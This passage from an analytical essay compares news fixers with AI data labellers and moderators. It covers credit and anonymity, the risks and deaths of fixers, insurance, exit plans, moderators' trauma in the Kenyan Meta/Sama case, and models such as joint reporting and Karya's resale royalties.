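Contributors also need to know the rules for credit before they start. *With Registered Reports Towards Large Scale Data Curation* (2020) proposes that researchers publish in advance how many labelling tasks earn authorship, how they will order the names, and what people who fall short will receive. The last may matter most to workers, because without it someone who stops just below the threshold could end up with nothing.

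Ousidhoum and colleagues would rely less on numbers. They recommend authorship for everyone who helps to select the data, design the labelling or write the paper. Project leaders should tell annotators from the start that they can become authors, for example by analysing errors in their language or explaining difficult examples. Like the six Mexican conditions, these criteria reward judgement more than hours. The weakness of both is that a labeller whose client only lets her label can't qualify, however many items she completes.

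Such opportunities are easier to offer to a small group. *AUTALIC* gave its nine students mentoring and a chance to join other parts of the research, in addition to authorship. An outsourcing firm with 1,000 annotators could not do this for everyone, but it could invite experienced workers to help revise the instructions, and credit those who did by name.

Gao and colleagues let participants help make decisions but did not list them as authors. Between December 2024 and October 2025, participants from 35 countries changed the categories they were using to label news reports, for example by adding one for passive phrasing that excuses the killer. Some led discussion groups, and two later proposed a study of the disagreements in the data. Some participants might have qualified as authors under the rules that Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend. The paper's six authors are all from the research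 team, and they thank the participants in the acknowledgements.

However, the paper handles privacy well. It names participants in the acknowledgements but attributes their quotes to codes such as P44, so readers can see who took part without knowing who said what. A newsroom could use the same method for a fixer who wants credit for a long investigation but doesn't want readers to connect her with a particular source.

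Gao and colleagues also found it harder to pay people than to thank them. Their universities had little experience of paying people around the world, so some payments were late and researchers had to advance funds. In a feedback survey, participants asked for public recognition, mentoring and training as well as money.

*MedFabric*'s documentation gives the annotators' hourly rate, background and country, and explains how the researchers recruited them. Readers can use this to judge whether the pay was fair, which they couldn't do from a list of names. But the released records identify the annotators only by letters, and the researchers discarded their personal details after checking their backgrounds. If one of the three annotators needed a reference in 2028, nobody could confirm from the project's files that she had worked on it. The researchers could have avoided this by asking each annotator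 whether she wanted her name kept in a separate, private record.

### Names, group credit and private proof

Local journalists such as Pigeonutt and Borpujari want bylines and a say in their title, and Soloff also wants prize eligibility. Some research participants have asked for authorship. Kenyan moderators and platform workers, however, have campaigned mostly over wages, hours and contracts. Apparently no one has published a survey on whether they want to be named publicly.

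Some data workers probably don't want to be named. A person who spent months labelling pornographic footage may not want an employer or relative to learn of it by searching for her name. Someone who judged political posts could face threats from the people whose posts she removed. For these workers, deciding whether to be named is much like a fixer's decision, and a client shouldn't make it for them.

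Group credit carries less risk than naming individuals. When an AI developer releases a model, it could publish how many people labelled or rated the data, in which countries, through which suppliers and at what pay. This would acknowledge the workers without exposing any of them. Unions and researchers could also compare the published pay with what workers say they received. But group credit would do little to help a worker find her next job, because she couldn't prove she belonged to the group.

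A certificate of experience, signed by the client or outsourcing firm, could fill that gap. It would state the dates and hours worked, the languages used, the types of task and the worker's accuracy. It could protect legitimate secrets if it left out the names of unreleased products and the client approved the wording in advance. It would also have to describe the job accurately, because calling a moderator a "customer representative", as Teleperformance's paperwork did, would hide the experience the certificate was supposed to prove.

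No developer or outsourcing firm seems to have published evidence that certificates lead to better work, but they are cheap enough to try, and each worker can decide who sees hers. She should receive one at the end of each project, before she loses access to the company's systems.

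## Protecting workers from harm during and after the job

Publishing a worker's name is only one way a job can put them in danger. Some fixers have died on assignment, and others have faced threats after their clients went home. Labellers who outline pedestrians don't face these risks, but people who screen violent or sexual material can develop illnesses that last much longer than their contracts. News organisations have had to decide what they owe to fixers in danger and to the families of those who died. AI developers can learn from what these organisations did and from what they should have arranged beforehand.

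### Three fixers who died

In March 2007 the Taliban kidnapped Daniele Mastrogiacomo, a reporter for the Italian newspaper La Repubblica, in Helmand province, along with his fixer, Ajmal Naqshbandi, and their driver. They killed the driver and freed Mastrogiacomo in exchange for Taliban prisoners, but they kept Naqshbandi and beheaded him in April.

In September 2009 the Taliban kidnapped Sultan Munadi, an Afghan reporter, and Stephen Farrell of The New York Times near Kunduz, where they were covering the aftermath of a NATO raid on hijacked fuel tankers. British troops freed Farrell four days later, but Munadi died in the gunfire. Farrell said he didn't know who had fired the shots, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Sultan Mohammed Munadi*. Afghan journalists, who had not forgotten Naqshbandi, signed a statement demanding a full account of the killing and compensation for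 Munadi's family, the committee reported in *Afghan journalists call for justice in Munadi's death* (2009).

The New York Times set up a fund for Munadi's family (Slattery, 2009, *NYTimes fund for Sultan Munadi's family*). The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 urged media companies in Afghanistan to train and insure all their journalists, including local staff and freelancers, and to support a solidarity fund for bereaved families without adequate insurance. Munadi worked for one of the best-known newspapers in the world, and his death made international news. The family of a driver or a provincial helper can't count on the same generosity, which is a good reason to prefer insurance to a fund set up after someone has died.

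Oleksandra "Sasha" Kuvshynova was 24 when Fox News hired her as a fixer shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 14 March 2022, artillery fire near Kyiv hit the car carrying her, the correspondent Ben Hall and the photojournalist Pierre Zakrzewski. Only Hall survived. Her parents later sued Fox. They allege that it ignored warnings from local officials and security experts about the area, where another journalist had died the day before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fox News sued by family of Ukrainian producer* (2024). South Carolina Public Radio's *Family of slain Ukrainian journalist sues Fox News, alleging a cover-up* (2024) reports that they also accuse Fox of fraud and defamation.

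Shane Thomson, a security contractor who was advising the team, joined the lawsuit. He says he advised against the trip and that Fox then tried to blame him for the deaths, according to Top Class Actions. Fox replied that the safety of its journalists had always been its first priority. A Manhattan judge refused to dismiss the whole case and let it go to discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence, according to amNewYork's *Manhattan judge greenlights negligence case of slain Ukrainian journalist*. The judge's decision doesn't mean that Fox was negligent, but the allegations point to a weakness in any right to refuse dangerous work, because a fixer can act on a warning only if somebody passes it on to her. A client could require its security adviser to brief everyone who will be in the car, including the fixer and the driver.

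### What the death counts include

In 2025, 129 journalists and media workers died in connection with their work, the most since the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) began keeping records in 1992, according to its *Record 129 press members killed in 2025* (2026). CPJ defines journalists as people who regularly cover news or comment on public affairs, and media workers as support staff, such as fixers, drivers and translators. The count includes deliberate killings as well as accidental deaths in war zones or on dangerous assignments, and researchers look for at least two credible sources in each case.

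CPJ's database has a field for whether each person was local or foreign, but the annual report doesn't give totals. Its other figures imply that at least 83 of the 129 people killed, or 64%, were local. Israeli fire killed 86 of the 129, and more than 60% of those, or at least 52 people, were Palestinians reporting from Gaza. Another 31 people died in Israeli strikes on two newspaper offices in Yemen. The foreign journalists who died included Antoni Lallican, a French photographer killed by a Russian drone in Ukraine.

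Most of the dead were probably not working as fixers, though some did work for foreign clients. Mariam Abu Dagga, who freelanced for the Associated Press, and Hussam al-Masri, a Reuters contractor, both died in the strike on Nasser hospital in Gaza in August 2025. The count is also a poor measure of the risk per day of work. David Rohde, an American reporter whom the Taliban kidnapped in 2008 with his local colleague and their driver, told Nieman Reports that local journalists die at a far higher rate than foreign correspondents. He may be right, but calculating a rate requires knowing how many local journalists were working, and the death count doesn't include that figure.

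CPJ's figure of 47 deliberate killings can also omit fixers, because outside the Israel-Gaza war the organisation does not record whether killers deliberately targeted media workers. If it classed a fixer murdered by a gang in Mexico as a media worker, it would count the death among the 129 but not the 47.

### The survey figure that nobody should use

Two accounts of Plaut and Klein's survey contradict each other on how often clients endanger fixers. The manuscript reports that 56% of fixers were never in danger, while Nieman Reports gives 56% as the share who were always or often in danger. The manuscript's figure fits better with the other findings, because Plaut and Klein write there that security was not a major concern for fixers and repeat in Nieman Reports that money worried them more. But they could have based that explanation on a misread table, so the consistency doesn't prove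 that the figure is right. The summary that GIJC2017 published omits the figure, and the Reuters Institute repeated the more alarming version in 2022, after Kuvshynova's death. Only the original survey responses could show which version is correct, and until someone checks them, neither is a sound basis for policy.

The manuscript also reports that the vast majority of fixers had only ever turned down stories because of safety, a finding that doesn't depend on the disputed number.

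### Insurance and training

Large news organisations often give their staff hostile-environment training, life insurance and medical evacuation cover. Freelancers and fixers often have to pay for these themselves, according to Plaut and Klein. Vudi Xhymshiti, who runs a production agency, told the Reuters Institute in 2022 that clients must add fixers to their life and health policies. If he were disabled on a job, he said, he would still need a way to make a living. ARTICLE 19 had made much the same demand in 2009, which suggests that insuring fixers has not become routine, although some clients may do so without announcing it.

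The same insurance policy may protect a fixer less than a correspondent. Suppose the policy pays two years' earnings after a death. The family of a correspondent on $80,000 a year would get $160,000. A fixer who worked 60 days a year at $150 a day would have earned $9,000, so her family would get $18,000, even though the two had been in the same car. It would be fairer to pay the same sum for everyone on the assignment. Cover for a flight home is also useless to a fixer who already lives in the country, so her policy should instead pay for local treatment and lost income. The client also has to check that the policy applies in war and includes any helpers the fixer hires.

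Training is more widely available than insurance, but many people still go without it. The Reuters Institute reported that almost half of the respondents to the global survey of conflict reporters had received no safety training before entering a conflict zone, and that a quarter had worked without safety gear. Around a quarter had been arrested. Most respondents were freelancers, with an average age of 47. The results are preliminary and don't show whether trained reporters came to less harm. That would be hard to establish, because people who expect the most danger are probably the most likely to take a course.

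Journalists at higher risk reported no more employer support than others did, and felt less comfortable discussing threats with colleagues, according to CNTI's *Journalists Who Face High Risks Require Better Security Practices to Provide News*. One respondent to the conflict survey feared losing future assignments by revealing too much. A client that asks freelancers about their safety should therefore let them reply to someone who has no say in whether they get more work.

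### Turning down a dangerous job

Experienced fixers already refuse some work. Vicente Calderón of Tijuana Press told the Reuters Institute that he passes on assignments when he isn't comfortable with the client's idea. He has seen other production crews take jobs he refused, then have their equipment stolen and be "held for a while". He said he can afford to lose a client, but someone just starting out might not be able to. Xhymshiti recalled giving in to clients' demands when he was young and needed the money.

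A right to refuse dangerous work is most useful to people with other income. A client can make it more useful to everyone else by promising to pay for the day if the fixer calls off a trip for safety reasons. Some fixers might invent a danger to get a paid day off, but they would risk losing the recommendations they depend on for work.

Some fixers charge more for danger. Emmanuel Dogbevi, a Ghanaian editor, told GIJN that a security guard once detained him while he was filming near an industrial site. He admits his risk assessment wasn't good enough. His fee now accounts for potential hazards and includes money for a lawyer, and he says $100 a day wouldn't cover the danger he faces. Shafa'atu Suleiman, a fixer in Nigeria, recalled a risky assignment that paid poorly and came without a contract. Higher pay can cover some of the costs of an arrest but doesn't make one less likely, and a fixer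 who needs the money may accept risks she would otherwise refuse.

The fixer also needs to know the risk, which can change quickly. Drones killed two journalists and media workers in 2023 and 39 in 2025, by CPJ's count. Two of those who died in Ukraine, Olena Hramova and Yevhen Karmazin, were in a vehicle about 12 miles from the front. A fixer who agreed in 2022 to work "away from the front line" would need to define that phrase differently today.

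The finished story can also endanger fixers, when it's too late for them to refuse the job. Ameera Harouda, a fixer in Gaza since 2004, often acts as the local sponsor whom foreign journalists need to enter, which makes her responsible for what they do. One client's final edit suggested that she had obtained an interview because she worked for Hamas. She could have corrected this if she had seen the report before broadcast.

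### After the correspondent leaves

Beauregard Tromp, the African conference convenor, wants clients and fixers to agree on an exit plan before the work starts. He doesn't specify what it should contain, but at a minimum a fixer would need to know whom to call if someone threatens her a month after the job, who would pay for a lawyer or a temporary move, and how long the client's promise lasts. *Reporting in Conflict Zones in Pakistan* (Baloch and Andresen, 2020) found that fixers faced death threats from militants and growing censorship from security agencies, while neither media organisations nor governments protected their interests.

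The state can't always take over the job of protecting a fixer from the client. Calletano de Jesús Guerrero, a Mexican editor who covered crime, had been under federal protection since 2014 because of threats, but he was shot dead in January 2025. An exit plan that only gives the fixer the phone number of a government protection scheme might not be much use.

Local journalists can also face legal trouble over a story that foreign journalists wrote. In Thailand, Chutima Sidasathian spent four days helping Reuters reach contacts whose trust had taken her years to win. Her own small news site, Phuketwan, later published a story based on a Reuters feature, and the Thai navy brought criminal charges over one paragraph quoted from it. In a comment under GIJC2017's article, the site's founder wrote that he and Sidasathian faced seven years in prison, got no help from Reuters and won the case, but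 that the site closed soon afterwards. These details come only from him, and the charges concerned what Phuketwan published rather than Sidasathian's work as a fixer. But a good exit plan would specify in advance whether the client will help if the authorities prosecute a local colleague over the client's reporting.

Trauma funds help some people whose clients offer nothing. The Rory Peck Trust, a charity for freelance journalists, runs one for Afghans, its only scheme for a single country. Pendry takes this as a sign of exceptional distress among locally hired staff in Afghanistan. The scheme may also reflect where donors chose to give. A fixer can apply to a fund without telling a client that she is unwell, but she has to know the fund exists, and it can run out of money.

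### The evacuation from Kabul

The largest test of what news organisations would do for local staff came in 2021, when the Taliban took over Afghanistan. In July, CBS News, CNN, The New York Times and 18 other news organisations asked the US government to help Afghans who had worked with American media. Some of these organisations later got their staff out on evacuation flights. Blacksin and Mitra (2023) argue in *Straddlers not Spiralists* that news organisations congratulated themselves too soon, because many fixers remained behind and were still vulnerable to retaliation in April 2022.

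Early that August, the US State Department opened a refugee route, known as Priority 2, to people who worked or had worked in Afghanistan for a media organisation based in the United States. The organisation had to refer them, and they had to leave Afghanistan on their own before officials would begin processing their cases. This excluded people who couldn't cross a border safely. Fixers who had worked only for British or French media needed another country's scheme.

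The referral rule was a particular problem for people further down the contracting chain. An American newspaper could have published a story that depended on TF, the "fixer of a fixer" from Herat, without having any record of his name. A client that wants to help such people in an emergency has to keep a secure list of everyone who worked on a story, and ask each person first if they want to be on it.

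The route also depended on American politics. President Trump suspended refugee admissions in January 2025. That October, his administration capped admissions for the following year at 7,500 and reserved most of the places for white South Africans. After that, Afghans who had qualified in 2021 but were still waiting in a third country had little prospect of admission.

The evacuation probably saved lives, and the fixers' clients carried it out openly under their own names. But it was an emergency operation, and the news organisations involved did not commit to doing the same for fixers elsewhere. It also didn't restore livelihoods, since most of the fixers in Pendry's study who had moved abroad had little or no work. An exit plan should therefore help people find work as well as leave.

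### Ordinary labelling and disturbing material

For most annotators, the worst exposure is long hours at a screen. The data workers GIZ describes still report back and wrist pain, eye strain, chronic fatigue, hair loss and stress-related skin conditions. GIZ does not count how many people have each symptom or separate labellers from moderators. Some workers skip breaks or delay meals to meet their targets. In the Philippines, a whole team can lose its days off if one member falls short, which gives colleagues a reason to police one another. This kind of harm has fairly ordinary remedies, such as lower quotas and proper breaks.

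Workers who view violent or sexual material face a different risk. GIZ cites earlier work that links such exposure to nightmares, panic attacks, depression, emotional numbness and, in some cases, suicide attempts. The former moderators and experts GIZ consulted described workers with lasting paranoia and trouble returning to normal social life. Because the participants were invited, their accounts can't show how common these problems are, but they do show that the effects can outlast the job.

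Job titles don't reliably separate the two groups. Michael Geoffrey Asia worked as an annotator in Kenya, but he spent his days labelling pornographic footage. Sama's project for OpenAI used only text, but it was so traumatic that Sama ended it early. A client should classify projects by what workers will see or read rather than by whether the contract calls the task labelling or moderation.

### The diagnoses in the Kenyan case

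The most detailed medical evidence comes from the lawsuit that 185 former Facebook moderators brought in Kenya against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined the 144 who volunteered. According to reports filed in December 2024, all 144 had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. PTSD is a lasting reaction to trauma that typically involves intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. He rated the PTSD symptoms as severe or extremely severe in 81% of them, most of whom had left the job at least a year earlier.

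Even if none of the 41 claimants who weren't examined had PTSD, 78% of the whole group would have it. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological harm are more likely to be ill than colleagues who don't, so the figure can't be applied to moderators in general. The claimants had also lost their jobs, and many had money worries, which can cause anxiety and depression. Meta's lawyers could reasonably ask how all 144 came to have the same three conditions.

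A comparison group would help to answer that question. Sama also employed people in Nairobi to label ordinary images, for similar pay and under similar pressure. If a doctor examined both groups without knowing which job each person had done, the difference between them would be a much better measure of the harm caused by the material. The existing diagnoses are still strong enough to justify a client limiting its moderators' exposure and paying for treatment before it knows whether a tenth or most of them will become ill.

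Some moderators in the same case who reviewed posts from Ethiopia also reported a danger much closer to a fixer's. They said in court filings that a rebel group, the Oromo Liberation Army, had threatened them for removing its content. According to the filings, Sama at first dismissed their reports but later sent one moderator the rebels had publicly identified to a safe house. These are the claimants' allegations, but they suggest that a moderator who judges content from her own community may need the same anonymity and emergency plan as a fixer, because people she has angered may know her or her family.

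More often, moderators fear their employer. GIZ reports that workers avoid in-house counselling for fear of losing their jobs, and in Kenya people in psychological distress risked dismissal. In Indonesia, mental health breaks count against workers' productivity scores or must be made up in unpaid overtime. Confidentiality agreements can also discourage moderators from telling a therapist what they saw.

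### What Ukrainian fixers found hard

Research on Ukrainian fixers helps show which parts of this strain come from the material and which from working conditions. For *We will deal with it after the victory*, Kotišová interviewed local producers and fixers who saw dead bodies, visited ruined towns and translated interviews with survivors of rape and torture. Workdays of 14 to 16 hours were not unusual. Andrii Kolesnyk compared the war to radiation, because someone who visits Chornobyl for a week gets a smaller dose than someone who lives there for years.

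Their distress had several causes. Mariia, who worked for NBC, had to explain over and over to foreigners that Ukraine had not provoked the war. Kateryna Malofieieva could not go to the funeral when her mother died in Donetsk. Resting could be hard too. Natalia Vlasenko fully grasped what she had seen only when she took a break.

In a Ukrainian survey from September 2022 that Kotišová cites, 97% of journalists had symptoms that may indicate depression, and 71% had taken no holiday that year. The 97% can't be compared with Kanyanya's results, because the survey covered journalists in general and measured symptoms, whereas he made diagnoses. The Dart Center, which specialises in journalism and trauma, advised against diagnosing post-traumatic stress in Ukrainian journalists while the war continued. Distress during a war is not necessarily an illness, and many people may recover once it ends.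 This objection applies less to Kenya's former moderators, who were no longer viewing the material when Kanyanya examined them, though those still in danger or looking for work remained under some stress.

Fixers also have some support that moderators lack. Andrii believes his work brings victory closer, and he can tell friends what he did that day. African participants in GIZ's consultations said workers often don't know what their data is for, and managers discouraged workers from discussing distressing content even with colleagues. But both groups have clients who neglect them. Kateryna was so unused to concern from news organisations that she almost burst into tears when a new client offered her mental health support.

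### Informed refusal, paid recovery and later care

A moderator can make an informed choice only if the client describes the work honestly. Teleperformance hired a man as a "customer representative" when the job was moderation, so he could hardly have weighed the risk. Applicants should get a written description of the worst material, how often it appears and how long they would spend on it each day. A written description is enough, since showing applicants disturbing images would harm people who haven't been hired. Some applicants will still misjudge how they will react, so workers also need to be able to change their minds later.

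For that to be a real choice, the supplier has to offer other work at the same pay. Calderón can turn down one client and wait for the next, but a moderator on a short contract may have no other income. A supplier that handles both street scenes and violent videos could easily move her between projects. If it handles only violent videos, the client could pay her for a notice period while she looks for other work.

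Fixers offer a modest example of time off for recovery. Mariia said that by August 2022 all the fixers she worked with had days off and holidays and worked in shifts. A named client's team seems to have made this change, though she didn't say whether the days off were paid or whether people felt better afterwards. Andrii thought rest was necessary after ten days to two weeks at the front, because tired people make bad decisions. Clients therefore have a selfish reason to pay for rest.

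A break helps moderators only if their quota drops too. Otherwise they have to work faster for the rest of the day. If a moderator who has to finish 50 tasks in a nine-hour shift takes an hour away from the screen, her quota should drop to about 44 (50 × 8 ÷ 9). Supervisors should also not count the break against her performance score, as happens in Indonesia.

Care after the contract ends matters because symptoms may last or may only become clear later. Dogbevi recommends that fixers include the cost of therapy in their fees. Labellers rarely set their own price, so the client would have to put the money aside. OpenAI's contracts with Sama covered 16,000 hours. An extra 50 cents an hour would have raised $8,000, or 4% of the contracts' value. Whether that would have been enough depends on how many people needed treatment and on local prices. Without such a fund, former moderators may have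 to pay for therapy themselves, and GIZ describes some women who did.

An independent clinic or charity should run the fund so workers can use it without telling their employer. The confidentiality agreement should explicitly allow them to describe the material to a doctor or therapist. Clinics also need staff who understand the work. African participants told GIZ that few specialists knew about moderation, and experts described group counselling in Indonesia as generic.

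There is little direct evidence that any of these measures prevents illness. Andrii and Natalia both say that talking to a psychologist helped them, but neither the fixers' nor the moderators' accounts include a comparison with people who got no help. GIZ's consultations provide stronger evidence that existing counselling often fails, partly because workers are afraid to use it.

At moderate cost, an AI developer could test shorter exposure and protected breaks by asking a supplier to introduce them in some teams a few months before others. An outside clinic would assess everyone at the start, when they leave and a year later. The order of teams should be random, since managers might otherwise give the breaks first to the teams coping worst. The supplier should see only the overall results, because workers who feared for their jobs would hide their symptoms and the trial would miss the people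 it was meant to help.

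## Making local workers partners or owners

A fixer can be well paid, credited and insured and still have no say in the story. Some reforms therefore make the fixer a co-author, a regular reporter or the owner of a company. Scholars disagree about whether this gives fixers more power or just a better title.

### Team members, entrepreneurs or neither

In *Foreign Correspondents and International Newsgathering* (2015), Murrell argues that fixers' work is partly editorial, not just logistical, and that foreign reporting is teamwork, because correspondents get most of their local information from fixers and keep exchanging ideas with them. Most of her evidence came from people who hire fixers. For *Baghdad bureaux*, an earlier article on the BBC and CNN in Iraq, she interviewed 20 correspondents, two senior managers and only five fixers. She also found that fixers mostly came from the English-speaking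 professional class, which limits how much local perspective they bring to the team.

In 2019 Murrell described some fixers as entrepreneurs who advertise online and set up companies. Ashraf and Phelan (2022), in *Journalism “fixers”, hyper-precarity and the violence of the entrepreneurial self*, object to the terms "team" and "entrepreneur". "Team" suggests a harmony that is hard to reconcile with one member being able to drop another at a moment's notice. "Entrepreneur" makes a lack of security sound like an opportunity, and encourages fixers to see danger as a way to get ahead of competitors.

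One of their examples is Aftab Ahmad, a Pakistani cameraman who earned about $300 a month from a national television channel. He made around $2,000 more a month selling footage to foreign outlets, at $200 to $300 a video. For one video, he secretly filmed al-Qaeda militants at the site of a drone strike, then swapped the disc before they could check his camera. Ahmad was enterprising, but he and his family bore the danger of his being caught, while his clients risked only the loss of one supplier.

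The two sides agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Murrell wrote that fixers can be "squeezed and then set aside", and Ashraf and Phelan say they don't dismiss practical attempts to improve fixers' conditions, including entrepreneurial ones. They disagree mainly about how much a fixer's influence on a story matters. Murrell sees that influence as a reason to recognise the fixer as a colleague. Ashraf and Phelan doubt that recognition means much while the client still controls the money, the final edit and the next assignment.

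In *Decolonizing Conflict Journalism Studies*, Kotišová and Deuze (2022) review studies of fixers in conflict zones and argue that most assume a division between Western correspondents and non-Western fixers. Even scholars who criticise the inequality between the two groups can then make it look natural. Blacksin and Mitra accept this criticism and propose calling such workers "straddlers", because they move between countries, cultures and professional roles.

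The labels "fixer" and "reporter" can mislead readers about who shapes a story. In *The Precarious Lives of Fixers*, Arjomand gives examples from Istanbul, using composite characters based on fieldwork between 2014 and 2016 to illustrate patterns rather than document particular events. "Solmaz", a former newspaper journalist, fixed for a visiting reporter, "Fred". After a terrorist bombing, Fred wanted to look for Islamic State recruiters in a conservative neighbourhood. Solmaz thought it too dangerous and didn't trust him with her sources, so they produced a story about falling tourism at the Grand Bazaar instead. She had largely determined what his readers learned about Turkey that day, but he left her name off the articles. "Karim", a Syrian fixer, had worked with a Canadian reporter for years, and they had taught each other about journalism and Syria. He risked his own contacts to help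 her profile the bomber. Karim's case suggests that a client who wants a partner should first offer repeated work.

### A co-producer on $100 a day

Ashraf's own experience is a good test of what a better title can do. In *Media, Molvi and Malala* (2020), he recalls how an editor from The New York Times met him in Peshawar in 2008 and teamed him with Adam Ellick, a reporter who flew in for short assignments. Ashraf, then a local television journalist, brought three written proposals. Ellick liked the one about girls' education in the Swat valley, where the Taliban had ordered girls to stop going to school. Ashraf was already thinking of filming Malala Yousafzai, the daughter of one of his sources.

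Swat was too dangerous for foreigners, so Ellick stayed in Islamabad while Ashraf and a cameraman drove into the valley in disguise. Malala's father was reluctant to let them in. Ashraf and Ellick agreed by phone to keep pressing him, and Ashraf pleaded at the door until he gave in. The footage of the family on the last day before the ban became the core of the documentary. The newspaper paid Ashraf $100 a day. He had proposed the story, supplied the source and run the shoot, each of which would make him a producer under the Mexican guide's conditions.

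Ellick was pleased with the tapes and offered Ashraf the title of co-producer. Ashraf accepted gladly and didn't ask for a contract, because he worried that any demand could cost him the assignment and he cared more about the schools. But the title gave him little control over the film. After its release he objected that shots of a dismembered body overshadowed the wider war. Ellick passed on the editors' view that the Taliban themselves had displayed such scenes in public.

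Ashraf writes that he also lost the co-producer role in the sequel, although he says he avoided a central part in it because of the danger. The newspaper reused his footage from Swat in two later films without crediting him. Its website didn't prominently list him as co-producer until he complained, and it later restored the credit when it merged the first two films. Ellick accepted an award in Berlin for the work without telling him beforehand, though he praised Ashraf's bravery in his speech. Ellick's side of these events appears only as Ashraf reports it, and Ashraf says he doesn't blame any individual.

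A contract could have given Ashraf the right to see the film before release, and a fee and a credit whenever the newspaper reused his footage. These terms might not have made the film safer for Malala, whom the Taliban shot in 2012. Ashraf admits that he too overlooked the danger to her family. During an interview in Islamabad, he thought Ellick wanted emotion on camera, so he asked Malala what she would do if armed men came for her father, and she wept. A partner with more power also has more responsibility for the people in the story, so he needs enough time and independence to refuse such a request.

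### Reporting as equals

In the Panama Papers investigation, reporters worked together and none served as another's fixer. Bastian Obermayer of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung received a leak of more than 11.5 million documents about offshore accounts. He and his colleagues shared the documents with reporters in more than 80 countries through the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Each reporter supplied local knowledge to the others and kept authorship of the resulting stories. Obermayer told Nieman Reports that nobody was senior to anybody else, and Robert Cribb of the Toronto Star called the arrangement far better than hiring a fixer.

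The series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2017, and the consortium used the same approach for the Paradise Papers later that year and the Pandora Papers in 2021. This makes joint reporting one of the more durable changes. But both men quoted in its favour worked for established newspapers in rich countries. Each newsroom presumably paid its reporters its usual rates, so colleagues with equal standing on the story could still have very different salaries.

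Partnership also suits some stories much better than others. It works well for a leaked database, because reporters can search it from their own desks and every partner needs the others' knowledge. But a correspondent who wants to meet migrants in Mexico needs someone to find them and has no document to offer in return. Local freelancers without a newsroom may be unable to join a project that pays nothing until publication.

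Round Earth Media, an American non-profit, brought the idea closer to ordinary foreign reporting by pairing an American reporter with a local journalist and giving both equal editorial credit. Nieman Reports described the arrangement in 2017 but didn't give either person's fee. Anyone copying the model should decide in advance who can stop publication if the two disagree, since the partner who stays in the country has more to lose.

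### Becoming a reporter or starting a company

Some fixers have moved into regular reporting. David Rohde helped local journalists such as Taimoor Shah in Kandahar become bylined reporters at The New York Times. A regular position can provide steadier work than one joint byline, but it doesn't always bring equal terms. Hussain Dawar, a journalist from Pakistan's tribal areas, rose from fixer to stringer (a regular freelance contributor) for an American newspaper. He told Ashraf that he still earned a quarter of what his foreign colleagues did and had no medical cover, despite the danger. Even so, he was optimistic because his reports could now reach the world directly. Ashraf and Phelan see his enthusiasm as a sign of how thoroughly fixers accept an unequal system. But Dawar may simply have judged that the new job was better than the old one, even if it was still unfair.

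Other fixers have founded their own organisations. Amjad Tadros, a longtime fixer and producer for CBS News, founded Syria Direct, a non-profit in Jordan. By 2017 it had trained more than 100 Syrians to report on their own country. Tadros gained control over which stories to tell, and his trainees gained skills and an outlet. However, a non-profit has to keep finding donors, so it may end up depending on a foreign foundation instead of a foreign newsroom.

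Production companies run by fixers are more commercial. Plaut and Klein report that 20% of the journalist-fixers they interviewed had one, but that is only about two people, because journalist-fixers made up about 30% of their 35 interviewees. Their companies offered filming, editing and translation as well as fixing. The owners could charge international rates, and clients still paid much less than they would have at home.

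An owner keeps the margin that would otherwise go to an agency and can turn down a client without losing all income. Aftab Ahmad opened a studio that made wedding videos and then stopped taking dangerous news assignments. The business gave him a way out of the news trade, which a title or byline could not have done. But a fixer's company can also become another intermediary, like the Kabul fixers who subcontract work in the provinces. Whether its drivers and junior fixers benefit depends on what the owner pays them.

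### When clients could not travel

Many fixers moved into more senior roles during the pandemic, when foreign correspondents couldn't get to the countries they covered and relied on local people to report for them. Andalusia Soloff went from fixer to directing producer because the people she used to work under were stuck at home. She told GIJN in 2022 that clients realised "she can do it without us", and that many others had the same experience.

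Fixers in Ukraine, Israel and the Palestinian territories gave Johana Kotišová a less positive account. Many had more editorial freedom but also had to take over the correspondents' work, which added pressure and risk, according to *Local collaborators of war journalists are even more vulnerable* (2021), a University of Amsterdam announcement of her research. Isolation made their uncertain freelance lives harder. Kotišová argued that companies relying more heavily on these workers had a duty to provide insurance, training and psychological help.

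A fixer who does the correspondent's job for her old day rate has in effect taken a pay cut. In an invented example, a client used to pay $150 a day for a fixer and $400 for a visiting reporter, plus the reporter's flights and hotels. If the fixer now does both jobs for $250, she earns two-thirds more and the client saves $300 a day plus the travel costs. A fixer can make the same comparison when a client offers her a bigger role.

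Many companies and correspondents told Kotišová they intended to keep working closely with local colleagues after the pandemic. No one seems to have checked how many did. Soloff still described herself as promoted in 2022, so the change lasted for at least some people. But by then correspondents could travel again, and hundreds went to Ukraine and hired fixers as before. The promotion had depended on closed borders, much as high rates depend on a shortage of fixers. To keep the promotion, a fixer would have needed to use the months of direct commissions to get a contract as a producer or correspondent.

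### Karya: high pay and a share of resales

In data work too, the labeller normally gets only the original fee, even if the client sells the dataset many times or trains several models on it. Karya, an organisation in Bengaluru that grew out of research at Microsoft, tries to change this. It pays people in India, many of them in villages, to record speech and do other language tasks on a phone. It promises to pass the proceeds from any resale of the data to the workers who produced it.

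TIME reported in July 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Since 2021 it had paid about $800,000 to some 30,000 people, an average of $27 each, or a little over five hours' work at $5 an hour. Karya capped each person's earnings at about $1,500, roughly India's average annual income, so that others could have a turn. This design spreads money widely among poor people, but it can't replace a job. The numbers are three years old, and Karya may have grown a great deal since.

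The royalty could be worth much less than the wage. Suppose 1,000 people each record five hours of speech and a second buyer pays $20,000 for the dataset. If all of it goes to the speakers, each gets $20 on top of the $25 they have already earned in wages. If nobody else buys the data, they get no royalty. A client copying Karya should therefore pay a good wage first and treat the royalty as a bonus. Anyone assessing the scheme should ask how much Karya has paid out in royalties, how many people received them, and how it traces former workers who have changed their phone numbers.

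Royalties are easiest to calculate when a dataset is sold as a separate product. An AI developer that trains its own model on the data may never resell it, and nobody can say what share of the model's revenue comes from one person's recordings. A fixed fee for each new model trained on the data would be simpler, though workers would need an auditor to find out when the developer had reused their data. A share of the proceeds also doesn't give workers a vote. Karya's managers still choose the clients, the tasks and the cap.

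### Masakhane and the Data Workers' Inquiry

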